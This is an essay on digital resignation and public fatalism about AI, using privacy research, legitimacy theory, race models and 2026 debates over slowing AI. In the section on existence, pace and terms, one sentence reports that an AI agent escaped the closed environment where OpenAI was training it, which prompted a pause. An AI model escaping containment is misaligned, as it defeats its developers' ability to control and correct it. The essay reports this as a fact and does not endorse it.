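# Digital resignation and public fatalism about AI: do they undermine legitimate oversight?

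## What resignation, fatalism and legitimate oversight mean

Digital resignation is what people feel when they want to control the information companies hold about them but believe they cannot. Draper and Turow (2019) define it this way in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*. They regard it as a rational response to commercial surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it. Many people already believe they have no say in what happens to their data, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has raised the wider question of whether they now feel the same about AI as a whole.

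Oversight of AI depends in several ways on what ordinary people say and do. Some developers ask the public which values their systems should follow. Legislators cite public demand when they propose rules, and companies cite the user's agreement when they collect data. People who have given up may answer carelessly, stay silent or click "accept", and an official who takes those responses at face value may learn little about what those people want.

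### Four states that look alike from outside

Suppose a bookkeeper named Ruth uses accounting software that has added an AI assistant. New terms let the company train its models on whatever she types, including notes about her clients. She dislikes this but clicks "accept" because she has ten years of files in the program and a deadline to meet. In the spring, the government opens a consultation on rules for AI. Ruth sees a headline about it and does not respond. In June, a polling company calls, and she tells the interviewer that she wants strict rules for AI companies.

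The company's records show that she consented, the consultation received nothing from her, and the poll counts her as a supporter of tough regulation. An observer has to guess at her state of mind to reconcile these.

She may feel powerless. She thinks somebody could write strict rules and that they could work, but that nothing she does will help to bring them about. Or she may believe that the outcome is inevitable and that even a minister or chief executive could not change it. This belief is mainly about the world rather than about her. She may distrust the institutions, expecting the company to break its own terms and the ministry to ignore her reply. Distrust alone does not make people passive, since someone who distrusts a company but thinks she can beat it may well hire a lawyer. Finally, she may not care, and may have said "strict rules" because it was an easy answer to give a stranger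 on the telephone.

Her click fits all of these. She may also have weighed the assistant's usefulness against the loss of privacy and decided it was worth it. Someone is digitally resigned only if she wants control and believes she cannot have it, so a person who is indifferent or content is not resigned.

The states are worth separating in practice because they need different remedies. If the ministry published what it had done with each reply to its last consultation, it might win back a citizen who distrusted it or thought her own reply would not count, but it would not win back one who thinks that no ministry can affect the result.

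People often don't distinguish these states in ordinary speech. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of AI use among computing students, one student described peers who say they will never get a job, give up, and then use AI more because it saves them work. Another described peers who say they don't care, since they will have AI in the future anyway and only want the degree. What sounds like apathy in this second group may be resignation, because the reason they give for not caring is a forecast about AI. Both students were describing other people, so we can't tell from their remarks which it was.

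### Inevitability, AI resignation and fatalism

An inevitability claim is a statement that some AI development will happen whatever anyone decides. It may concern AI's existence, its pace or its terms, such as whose data companies use and what the law requires of them. A person can be right that AI will exist but wrong that its pace or terms are fixed. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a language model, but that does not mean Ruth's software company must be free to train one on her client notes.

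Speakers easily shift from one version to another. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses at the US Senate's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 often suggested that AI's development was unavoidable. It quotes the line "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," which is a claim about AI's existence. The paper's criticism of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is about pace. He told senators that his worst fear was that developers would cause significant harm to the world, yet he would not consider regulation to slow the technology down. The paper acknowledges that Altman never called AI inevitable outright, but finds the assumption implicit throughout his testimony. That inference is open to challenge, because a witness can oppose slowing AI down without thinking it impossible.

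AI resignation is a sense of having little power to act on a future in which AI seems inevitable. *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff, 2026) bases its theoretical account of the concept on workshops with German high school students aged 15 to 18. Unlike digital resignation, which is about data, AI resignation is about the future. One eleventh-grade student had always wanted to become an architect but was no longer sure, thinking that AI would probably be able to do the job soon, a worry that no privacy setting could have addressed.

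Siebold and colleagues also distinguish self-efficacy, a person's sense that they can shape outcomes, from what they call the power to act, the possibilities that the person's situation really offers. The two can differ. If Ruth thinks the ministry reads no replies when it reads them all, better information might change her mind. But if it does read none, her low opinion of consultations is accurate, and it is the ministry that needs to change.

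Fatalism about AI is the belief that nothing the public does will affect how AI develops. Unlike AI resignation, it does not require wishing things were otherwise, so an enthusiast who looks forward to every new model can be a fatalist. It is also weaker than a belief in inevitability. Someone who thinks five executives will decide everything, but could decide differently, is a fatalist about the public's role without believing the outcome is fixed.

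### Terms from privacy research and psychology

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they do to protect it. In *Privacy cynicism* (2016), Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini credit the phrase to Susan Barnes, who used it in 2006 to describe the contrast between adults who worried about privacy and teenagers who disclosed a great deal online.

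Hoffmann and colleagues propose the term privacy cynicism for distrust of those who handle data combined with a feeling of powerlessness, which together make protection seem pointless. They describe it as a way of coping and compare it with trust, which also lets a person go ahead despite risk. Someone who trusts a company expects it to behave well, while a cynic expects harm and holds forces beyond her control responsible for it. Ruth could be resigned without being cynical if she believed every word of the company's terms and disliked them for that reason. Researchers do not use the word resignation in quite the same way. In a later chapter, *Privacy cynicism*, Ranzini, Lutz and Hoffmann list it as one of cynicism's four dimensions, beside mistrust, powerlessness and uncertainty, whereas Draper and Turow use it for the whole condition.

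Learned helplessness, a term from experiments on animals, is passivity after repeated exposure to bad events that one's actions could not affect. The review *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* explains that the perceived lack of control can persist where control might still be possible. Digital resignation does not require people to underestimate their control in this way.

Political scientists and psychologists distinguish several kinds of efficacy, the sense of being able to achieve something. Internal efficacy is the belief that one can understand and take part in politics. External efficacy is the belief that institutions respond when people take part. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can bring about change by acting together. Ruth, who handles confidential records for a living, may feel able to write a good consultation reply (high internal efficacy) but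 expect nobody to act on it (low external efficacy). She may still think that her professional association could force the software company to rewrite its terms (high collective efficacy). These differences can be measured, at least in part. In *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991) found that four survey questions on internal efficacy captured a single concept, distinct from both external efficacy and political trust. A poll that asks people only whether they "have a say" therefore leaves much of their sense of efficacy unmeasured.

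An adaptive preference is one that a person has lowered to fit what she believes is available. If the pollster calls again in three years and Ruth says she is happy with the terms, she may have changed her mind on the merits, or she may have stopped wanting what she thought she could not get. Resigned people still want it, but people whose preferences have adapted no longer say they do, which makes them much harder to identify in a survey.

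### What makes oversight legitimate

Legitimacy is the rightful standing of a rule or rule-maker, which is different from people's willingness to tolerate it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity and its collapse*, notes that governments can obtain compliance by threats or rewards, and that people usually obey the law out of habit. Beliefs about legitimacy become important when a rule requires something people do not want to do and could evade at low risk. Governments need stronger justification for heavier sacrifices. Compliance is therefore poor evidence of legitimacy, since people may obey a rule equally well whether they are resigned to it or persuaded by it.

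In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) uses Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two ways a rule could be justified to someone who dislikes it. Input legitimacy, the "by", requires that binding decisions come from the authentically expressed preferences of a community's members. Output legitimacy, the "for", requires that decisions serve their common interest, which includes solving problems they cannot solve individually or through the market.

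Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added "throughput", the quality of the procedure that connects participation to policy. It covers whether the process works, whether decision-makers answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see the process, and whether it is inclusive and open to consultation. She argues that good policy and participation can each partly make up for weakness in the other. Good procedure, in her view, can't make up for weakness in either, but corrupt, incompetent or biased procedure damages public confidence in both.

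Ruth's vote and the pressure she puts on her representative are input. Whether the rules protect her client notes is a question of output, and they might do so even if she never takes part. The consultation is harder to classify because Schmidt counts the demands that groups make of elected politicians as input, but the role of organised interests inside policy-making as procedure. The test for procedure is whether access is balanced between business and other groups. If software companies send most of the replies and bookkeepers send none, the procedure is open to criticism even though nobody excluded the bookkeepers.

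Scharpf cites the Roman maxim *volenti non fit iniuria*, which holds that a person who has consented to something cannot complain of injury from it. A company that cites Ruth's click as consent relies on much the same idea. But Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about public authorities, and Scharpf was concerned with power backed by state coercion. A software company cannot fine or imprison Ruth. How far their standards apply to it depends partly on how easily she could leave.

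### What an alignment target is

An alignment target is the set of values, rules or preferences that developers train an AI system to follow. Choosing one involves judgements that engineering tests cannot settle. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes a user who has had a bad day at work, has little in savings and no other job lined up, and asks an AI system for a letter of resignation with immediate effect. The system could first discuss savings, health insurance and a possible leave of absence, then write whichever letter the user decided on. That takes time, and the user may feel lectured. Or it could simply write the letter, on the ground that adults know their own situation and that a decision which looks impulsive may follow years of thought. The user may then regret a permanent decision made after a bad day.

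Reasonable people disagree about which is better, and the developer's choice will apply to every user who makes a similar request. A developer who wants that choice to have some public standing can ask people what they prefer. Asking them gives the choice input legitimacy, in Scharpf's sense, only to the extent that their answers are authentic. Someone who thinks the company will do as it likes may not answer, or may describe the behaviour she expects instead of what she wants.

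### A chain of four links

The argument that fatalism undermines legitimate oversight consists of four claims:

1. **Fatalism about AI exists among the public, and is common enough to matter.** People who sound fatalistic may instead be angry, distrustful or bored with the subject.
2. **It changes what people do or say.** Siebold and colleagues hold that resignation weakens political pressure for stricter regulation. Yet a fatalist may answer consultations out of duty, and Ruth asked for strict rules as soon as somebody rang her.
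3. **The change distorts public input into AI values, the mandate for regulation, or consent.** Silence does not always distort. If the people who stay away hold the same mix of opinions as those who reply, the consultation reaches the same result without them.
4. **The distortion makes oversight less legitimate.** A regulator with a sound procedure and good results might lose little by it, and a rule that never rested on public input cannot lose legitimacy because the input was poor.

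The argument needs all four links, and any one can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. A survey in which most people call AI inevitable is evidence about whether fatalism exists, but it doesn't show whether fatalism changes how they behave. The damage may also be uneven. Ruth's click is weak evidence that she agreed to anything, but in her answer to the pollster she plainly asked for regulation. Her resignation could therefore undermine a claim that she consented without weakening the mandate for regulation, which her answer could even strengthen.

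## The case that fatalism about AI is cultivated and weakens oversight

People who regard fatalism as a threat to oversight mostly blame companies for it, not the public. If Ruth has concluded that she can't control what happens to her client notes, they would say she learned this from years of dealing with firms that profit when she gives up.

Draper and Turow made this argument about personal data. Other researchers had already found that many people thought it futile to protect their privacy. Draper and Turow argued that people hand over data because refusing seems pointless, and that this feeling comes partly from the conduct of the companies that gain from it. Advertisers and retailers give a different explanation for the privacy paradox, in which people say they care about privacy but give up their data anyway. They say these people have made an informed choice, and they have used the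 paradox to argue against government intervention, according to the journal Policy & Internet's introduction to an interview with Draper. If Draper and Turow are right, people's willingness to hand over data doesn't prove that they are satisfied, because the industry has discouraged them from refusing.

This kind of resignation is rational in the ordinary sense. Someone who spends an evening on her privacy settings and sees no benefit has good reason not to spend another. In Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025), Rohan Grover and Josh Widera conclude that addressing whatever makes people feel helpless is likely to achieve more than nudging them towards different choices.

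### Four practices that encourage resignation

Draper and Turow call the practices placation, diversion, jargon and misnaming. A company can engage in all four without telling an outright lie.

Placation means soothing people's worries without changing the conduct that caused them. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looks for something similar in privacy policies, where a reassuring statement may contradict another part of the same document. In AI products, the closest equivalent may be a promise that is true but doesn't cover the practice at issue. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers of cars with driver-assistance software, mostly Teslas. One had read Tesla's privacy agreement and was satisfied that only Tesla was collecting his data. Another thought the company's protections were "pretty ironclad". The drivers minded the sharing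 of their data much more than its collection, so a promise not to share it would reassure them and still let the manufacturer record their driving and train its software on the recordings.

Diversion draws attention away from the disputed practice, often by offering people a little control over something else. Cookie banners, for example, ask visitors to choose among kinds of tracking but not whether the site should track them at all. Tesla owners can request a copy of their data through an online portal, which can take up to 30 days. Only one of the drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed, a privacy researcher in California, managed to get hers. It recorded when each door opened, the tyre pressure and the car's speed second by second, and the detail surprised her. The log showed her a good deal about the collection but gave her no way to stop it. Some chatbots offer more control than the portal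 does, through a switch that keeps a user's conversations out of future training, but users have to find the switch themselves.

Jargon is the easiest of the four to recognise. *Barriers and beliefs*, a study of how university teachers understand data collection in higher education, describes software licences written in legal language that users often cannot understand but must accept to use the product. Ruth's new terms might let the company use "inputs" for "model development", and she would have to work out that her notes about clients are inputs. Lawyers have legitimate reasons for using defined terms, so difficult language alone is poor evidence that anyone wanted to discourage her.

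Misnaming gives a practice a label that suggests something better. The standard example is "privacy policy". *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) asked American adults whether the phrase meant that a site would not share their information without permission, and found that 56% got this wrong or could not answer. OpenAI has labelled the ChatGPT setting that allows training on a user's conversations "Improve the model for everyone". The label accurately describes the purpose, but it makes turning the setting off seem like refusing to help everyone.

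These examples show that the practices exist, but they are much weaker evidence that the practices produce resignation. Perry and Ammari interpret their drivers as resigned, but thirteen of the sixteen had no particular worry about their cars, and ten thought the data was necessary for improving the technology. Asked about being worried for his privacy, one said, "Maybe I should be but I'm not". Resignation involves wanting control, and this driver did not seem to want it. The term better fits the five who believed that outsiders already had their data and accepted this as inevitable.

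### When people stop imagining alternatives

Giving up on privacy settings matters little for oversight if people still want a privacy law. Resignation is more serious if they can no longer imagine how things could be different. *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (Dencik and Cable, 2017) describes this condition in Britain after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, leaked documents in 2013 about mass surveillance by the American and British governments. The paper examines whether the British public's quiet reaction meant consent.

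In 2015 they held ten focus groups around the United Kingdom, with 52 people in all, and interviewed 11 political activists. They told the focus groups beforehand only that the discussion would be about digital media, to avoid attracting people who already had strong views. Participants were uneasy about data collection, felt they had little power over it, and mostly did nothing. "It's just going to happen," one young man said. "Get used to it, I guess."

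Dencik and Cable call this surveillance realism, after "capitalist realism", the critic Mark Fisher's phrase for the sense that no alternative to capitalism is imaginable. People are uneasy about surveillance but treat it as normal. Dencik and Cable conclude that the public was resigned to surveillance and had not consented to it, and that this undermines its democratic legitimacy.

The study's findings about activists are more telling. These activists were not apathetic, since they campaigned for a living or in their spare time on the environment, workers' rights or the arms trade. Yet most left surveillance to specialist digital rights groups. They thought resisting it took expertise they lacked and would drain resources they needed elsewhere. A campaigner against the arms trade said that Snowden's revelations had not changed any aspect of how the group worked.

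Still, the phrase "resignation, not consent" simplifies what participants said. Many thought surveillance was justified for catching terrorists and criminals, which is at least partial consent. Others knew little about the leaks, and some confused Snowden with other leakers, so it is hard to say what they were resigned to. Muslim participants, who felt that the state was watching them in particular, were more openly critical. The researchers did not choose the groups to be statistically representative, and they make no claim about how many Britons felt this way.

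### AI resignation in German schools

Siebold and colleagues make an argument about AI similar to the one Dencik and Cable made about surveillance. In 2024 and 2025, they held workshops with pupils on subjects including data protection, predictive analytics and the stories people tell about AI. The pupils repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and doubted that they could affect it.

The researchers trace this to four "contradictory pulls", in which either choice leaves pupils feeling less in control. The first is between enthusiasm and dependency. Pupils enjoy their apps and chatbots but feel captured by them, and those who withdraw risk losing touch with friends. One boy had noticed that he was never bored any more because he always reached for TikTok, and asked, "Like, what else am I supposed to do?"

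Pupils face a similar bind in schoolwork. ChatGPT makes homework easy, and pupils who avoid it may fall behind classmates who don't, but those who use it worry that they are losing the ability to think. "I think we're all just getting dumber," one said. Pupils also set limits on their own screen time but usually end up switching them off. They tend to blame weak willpower and seldom mention that designers built the apps to hold their attention. Finally, pupils are supposed to plan for the future, but they suspect that AI will take the jobs they want, as the would-be architect did, and that employers may one day hold their online past against them.

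Siebold and colleagues regard privacy resignation as narrower than AI resignation, which also covers how pupils learn, how they manage themselves and what they expect to become.

Their boldest claim is that resignation stabilises the power that produces it. When people go on using systems they distrust, or stop thinking that technology could be different, they help make AI's spread as inevitable as they believed it to be. For example, if every pupil in a class uses a chatbot because he assumes the others will, the assumption comes true, and a pupil who would rather not use one is then right to think that abstaining will put him at a disadvantage. The researchers describe such strategies of power as emerging from many separate decisions rather than a master plan, although they also say that companies encourage resignation and exploit it.

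The study interprets what the pupils said and does not estimate how common AI resignation is, in Germany or anywhere else. The workshops may have brought out some of the gloom, since pupils spent them discussing data extraction and predictions about their lives. The researchers also did not measure whether resigned pupils took less part in politics. They cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations, and argue that these engaged young people still see few ways to shape the future. That could be true, but it leaves open whether resignation has weakened oversight so far.

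### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Some of the resignation in these accounts comes from what people hear about AI, including from those who build it. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the technology's progress "inexorable" in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that April, adding, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was untenable because others would build it anyway.

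Critics think such statements are useful to the people who make them, whether or not they are true. If a legislator accepts that nobody can stop AI, the company no longer has to defend its decision to build it. Siebold and colleagues, relying on Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, describe executives who answer calls for regulation by saying that competitors would overtake them if they slowed down. That is a serious objection to asking one company to stop by itself, but a much weaker one to a rule for all of them, because the competitors would have to slow down too. Listeners who already feel there is no alternative are less likely to notice the difference.

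Amodei's bus metaphor fits the critics' argument less well. He denies that anyone can stop AI but insists that people can affect how it arrives, which comes close to inviting them to regulate its terms. A reader who believed him might give up on a pause but take more interest in the rules. Altman's image leaves less for the public to do. The strategic argument therefore works best against claims that AI's pace and terms are inevitable, as well as its existence. Researchers who treated every use of the word "inevitable" as an attempt to discourage the public would overcount such attempts.

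Grover and Widera think that talk of this kind helps bring about what it describes. They compare phrases such as "the end of privacy" to what the philosopher J. L. Austin called performative utterances, which perform an act by being spoken, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The comparison is a little too strong, because a promise takes effect as soon as someone makes it, while announcing the end of privacy helps end it only if listeners believe the announcement and stop defending their privacy. It is closer to a rumour that a bank is failing, which can ruin a sound bank if enough depositors believe it. Grover and Widera blame journalists as well as companies, because reporting one misuse of data after another without ever mentioning a remedy adds to the helplessness.

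Companies can also weaken opposition by dividing it. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) lists defeatism among the attitudes that keep people who might resist AI companies from acting together. One of its examples is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering charity whose famous advertisements, according to the paper, served corporate interests. Asking people to pick up their litter directs their attention to their own conduct and away from the firms that make the packaging. The pupils who blamed themselves for their screen time also focused on their own conduct, though no advertisement had prompted them to.

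### Resignation among those who make the rules

Kokas (2024), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation in policymaking*, argues that American policymakers are resigned too, so a public that has given up may not be able to rely on them for good rules. She writes that their frequent warnings about Chinese influence in the United States obscure their own "systematic resignation" to weak oversight at home. Her commentary compares national, regional and sector-specific policy, and links weak domestic rules to the movement of Americans' data to China without their clear consent.

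Kokas's most useful point for the wider case is that weak policy enables users' resignation to continue. Ruth sees no law that protects her notes, so she reasonably concludes that protest is useless and doesn't write to her representative. The representative hears from software companies but not from bookkeepers, and on that evidence reasonably concludes that the subject can wait.

But resignation is an odd word for legislators, who, unlike Ruth, can at least propose a privacy statute. A legislator who lacks the votes may well be resigned, but one who has them and prefers to leave the industry alone has made a choice, and calling that choice resignation makes it sound more excusable than it is. McGuigan and colleagues, in *The After Party*, stretch the term further, to advertising companies that are resigned to new privacy restrictions and promise "privacy-preserving" designs while continuing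 to depend on flows of data. Such companies may simply be complying as little as they can.

The case also depends on someone misreading the public's silence. In *Too old, too foreign, too replaceable*, a senior clinical data analyst interviewed about AI at work described how this happens: "My silence becomes evidence that I had no problem." The analyst felt that the people most affected could not safely speak, and kept quiet out of fear rather than fatalism. An employer who hears no objection may be unable or unwilling to tell the difference.

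### The case as premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Companies that collect data and build AI routinely use practices that make individual control difficult or make it look pointless.** This is empirical, and anyone can check much of it by reading policies and trying the settings.
2. **These practices, together with talk of inevitability, lead people who want a say over AI to believe that they cannot have one.** This is empirical too, and it is a claim about causes. The interviews, focus groups and workshops are consistent with it but cannot establish it.
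3. **People who believe this press less for regulation, offer less input and accept terms they object to.** This is empirical.
4. **Companies and officials treat the resulting silence and acceptance as agreement.** This is empirical, and it may be true of some institutions but not others.
5. **Oversight loses legitimacy when it relies on agreement or input that does not express what people want.** This is a normative premise, which no survey could settle.
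6. **Companies therefore make the oversight of AI less legitimate when they cultivate fatalism about it.** This is the conclusion.

None of the premises requires a company to intend the result. *Privacy Washing* likewise measures contradictions in the text of policies without guessing at their writers' motives.

A critic may object that no evidence could count against this theory, because it fits whatever people do. If Ruth stays at home, companies have taught her to give up. If she joins a protest, she is demanding the control that they deny her. If she says she is perfectly happy, they have persuaded her, which is how Perry and Ammari explain drivers who showed little concern about their cars. The theory therefore doesn't predict any of these results. This is a good objection to the looser statements of the case, including Siebold and colleagues' claim that AI resignation "performs the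 very inevitability it presupposes". It does not apply to the second and third premises, because evidence could show either to be false.

To test the second, researchers could randomly give some users of a product plain terms and one switch that really stopped data collection, and give others the usual terms and menus. If both groups were equally resigned a year later, that would count against the theory, but not decisively, because changing one product might make little difference to people who use thirty others. A stronger test would compare countries before and after they enforced strict rules against these practices. If resignation stayed the same where the practices had largely disappeared, it would be hard to argue that they had caused it.

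The harm to oversight depends on the third premise. In the survey by Turow and colleagues, 74% of American adults counted as resigned and 79% called it urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information, so more than half of the sample must have been resigned and still called regulation urgent. But telling an interviewer this takes a few seconds, and the theory is about whether people do anything further. To test it, researchers would need to compare resigned people over time with others who were equally worried but still believed they had some control. If the resigned wrote to their representatives, joined campaigns and answered consultations just as often, the theory would be wrong about how resignation affects oversight, even if it were right about what causes resignation.

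## Three opposing views: the public is angry, the public is right, or its mood does not matter

Critics of the claim that companies cultivate public fatalism can argue that its supporters mistake anger for despair, since a person who feels she has no control over her data but still calls on Congress to act does not seem to have given up. Others agree that people feel powerless but think they are right, in which case companies hardly needed to cultivate the feeling. A third group holds that oversight can be legitimate even if most of the public has lost hope or interest.

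### The public is angry

To be angry, people need somebody to blame. Someone who is furious with a chief executive or a president over AI must think that leader could have acted differently, and someone who demands strict rules must think rules would work. On this argument, a public that distrusts both AI companies and the government, and wants tighter control of AI, would not be fatalistic.

The Associated Press, in *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), quoted two people with concerns about AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, objected that the government was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". She also rejected the argument that Americans must build AI because the Chinese are building it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, can picture self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate and worries about his job. "I really don't have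 anything I can do to control it," he said. Only Theusch sounds resigned, but a survey that just asked whether they were worried could count them together.

Distrust may even bring people into politics. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that Americans mostly dislike politics but dislike even more officials using their positions to enrich themselves. People who would rather avoid politics may therefore still demand a say, to keep such officials in check. If so, Ruth is more likely to write to a ministry she suspects of favouring software companies than to one she trusts.

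This argument works well against the claim that people believe AI's course is fixed, but less well against the claim that they feel powerless, because a demand for rules shows only that a person thinks rules could work. Stewart could be furious with the president and still think nothing she does will persuade him. Distrust gives people a reason to watch officials, but someone who thinks the officials have already sold out may see no point in watching. Better evidence would come from what angry people do, as when communities have fought data centres.

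### The public is right

Ruth may be right that her consultation reply would make no difference. It might be one of ten thousand the ministry receives, and the software companies can pay people to write theirs. It would be condescending to treat her low expectations as a symptom.

But one citizen has no more influence over interest rates, pensions or almost anything else a government does than over AI, and few people conclude that the public has no influence over pensions. Bookkeepers might be able to change the rules together even if none of them could do it alone. To be right about the public as a whole, a fatalist has to show that large numbers of people acting together would also fail.

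The usual reason for thinking they would carry on is that if one company or country slows down, another will overtake it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) examines this reasoning with simple games in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit. In an arms race, a player who builds alone also takes everything the other has, worth ten units. In what Grace calls a suicide race, any building destroys both players' ten units. A third game combines the two: building brings a 50% chance of disaster, and if the players escape it, the arms-race rules apply. One player's gains and losses are as follows.

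| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse one in the suicide race. With a 50% chance of disaster, the best choice is to copy the rival. If the rival builds, building loses six units instead of ten. If the rival holds back, building loses one unit and holding back loses nothing. With these payoffs, copying the rival is best for any chance of disaster between 45% and 90%, and building is always better below 45%.

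Grace says the numbers are made up. They show that competition does not automatically force everyone to race. When a player's best move is to copy its rival, it builds because it expects the rival to build, and a promise that both sides could verify would remove that reason. But a player who thinks disaster is unlikely will still see an arms race, and will have no reason to stop unless someone can change that belief or impose a penalty. Public pressure might do either, but it would have to reach more than one country.

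### Existence, pace and terms

Whether fatalists are right also depends on what they think is inevitable. The existence of the AI that people already use is settled, because developers have released capable models for anyone to download and no government could recover every copy. Arun Bahl, who runs the AI company Aloe, said in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) that "some version of AI is inevitable," then added, "but we have choice."

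The same confidence isn't justified for systems that nobody has built. In November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI more capable than people) than give up human control over the future. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want every leading developer to make the same commitment. They could hardly offer this commitment if they thought superintelligence was certain to arrive, though a sceptic may doubt that they would keep it.

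People do not build everything they can, even when it would be valuable. Grace lists technologies whose progress appears to have slowed drastically because of concerns about safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, organised a moratorium on their own work and later adopted guidelines that prohibited some experiments. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, although they have no explicit agreement against it and Grace thinks it would give them a competitive advantage. China imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies.

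These cases are weaker evidence about AI than the length of the list suggests. Many are delays, so they count more against the claim that a technology's pace can't be changed than against the claim that it will eventually exist. Editing the genes of babies would take decades to benefit a country, whereas AI companies can sell each new model and spend the money on the next. Regulators or scientists were also responsible for much of the restraint, so a fatalist could accept that the biologists stopped themselves and still believe that the public had no influence. Nuclear power and genetically modified food, which are also on Grace's list, are better evidence against fatalism because public opposition helped to slow both.

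In January 2026, Dario Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable because others would build AI anyway. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. His two positions may be consistent, because a slowdown that everyone joined would remove his earlier objection. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. They say the pause had "a real competitive cost".

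Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to use perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. But they did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

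President Trump rejected a slowdown and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays ahead. The Chinese government was no keener. Its foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", and experts expected no deal on a slowdown when Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

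After the September meeting, the United States announced a smaller agreement with China, for a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Ten days before the meeting, Trump had written that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. By November, he was saying that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

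This offers little encouragement to anyone who expects a slowdown soon. Still, the main obstacles were decisions by a few identifiable people, one of whom changed his language within two months. It may be reasonable to predict that nobody will slow AI down next year, but the events of 2026 do not support the much larger claim that nobody could. Grace also describes a habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay at all, though two extra years might be enough to write and pass a law.

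The claim that AI must come on its present terms is the hardest to defend. A government could require Ruth's software company to ask before training on her client notes, and it would not need China's agreement to do so. Grace, while complaining about regulation, reports that European data law and ethics reviews may have accounted for more than half the effort of running one survey. Grace admits to possibly misunderstanding the law, and the burden may have been excessive, but rules that can double the work of a survey clearly affect what people do. Companies can threaten to leave a country with strict rules, and a small country might then back down. That limits what some governments can demand, but it does not make any particular set of terms inevitable.

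Fatalists are therefore right that today's AI already exists and that one person acting alone has little influence over it. They have a case that the pace of AI cannot be changed for as long as Washington and Beijing refuse to slow down, but little case that the terms of its use cannot be changed. Oversight is no more legitimate when people are right to feel powerless. A ministry that throws Ruth's reply away has a worse procedure than one she wrongly believes does so.

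### The public's mood does not matter

People don't usually call air-safety rules illegitimate, even though few passengers have an opinion on how often mechanics should inspect an engine and hardly any would answer a consultation about it. Voters choose a government, the government appoints competent inspectors, and aeroplanes rarely crash. If an AI regulator did its job as well, Scharpf's output legitimacy might be enough, and it would not matter much that Ruth felt gloomy about AI.

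The economist Joseph Schumpeter's theory of democracy asks little of voters. *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) defines the democratic method as one in which individuals gain the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". The voters' main function is to install a government and to remove it when they have had enough of it. Schumpeter did not expect them to hold definite views on every question, and he thought politicians manufactured much of what passes for the people's will. When a group does have a real demand, it may lie dormant for decades until a leader takes it up. A resigned public that wants strict AI rules would therefore be an opportunity for an ambitious candidate, even if people had felt no hope before the candidate took up their demand.

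The candidate has to notice the demand, though, and voters who think it hopeless may never raise it with her. Schumpeter was also describing how democracies work, so his definition does not by itself show that their decisions are legitimate. He conceded that politicians can fool people for a while, and that what happens in the meantime may permanently change the course of events. AI changes every few months, so four years is a long time to wait for a chance to remove a government.

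Hibbing and Theiss-Morse suggest that limited participation could be legitimate as well as common, because people prefer it. Using a 1998 national survey and focus groups, they concluded that most Americans do not want to make political decisions, give much input or know the details. Most want democratic procedures to exist and be available in an emergency, but not to be visible from day to day. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse call this stealth democracy, after the bombers that radar can hardly detect. They ask why making people do something they dislike should persuade them that a system is more legitimate.

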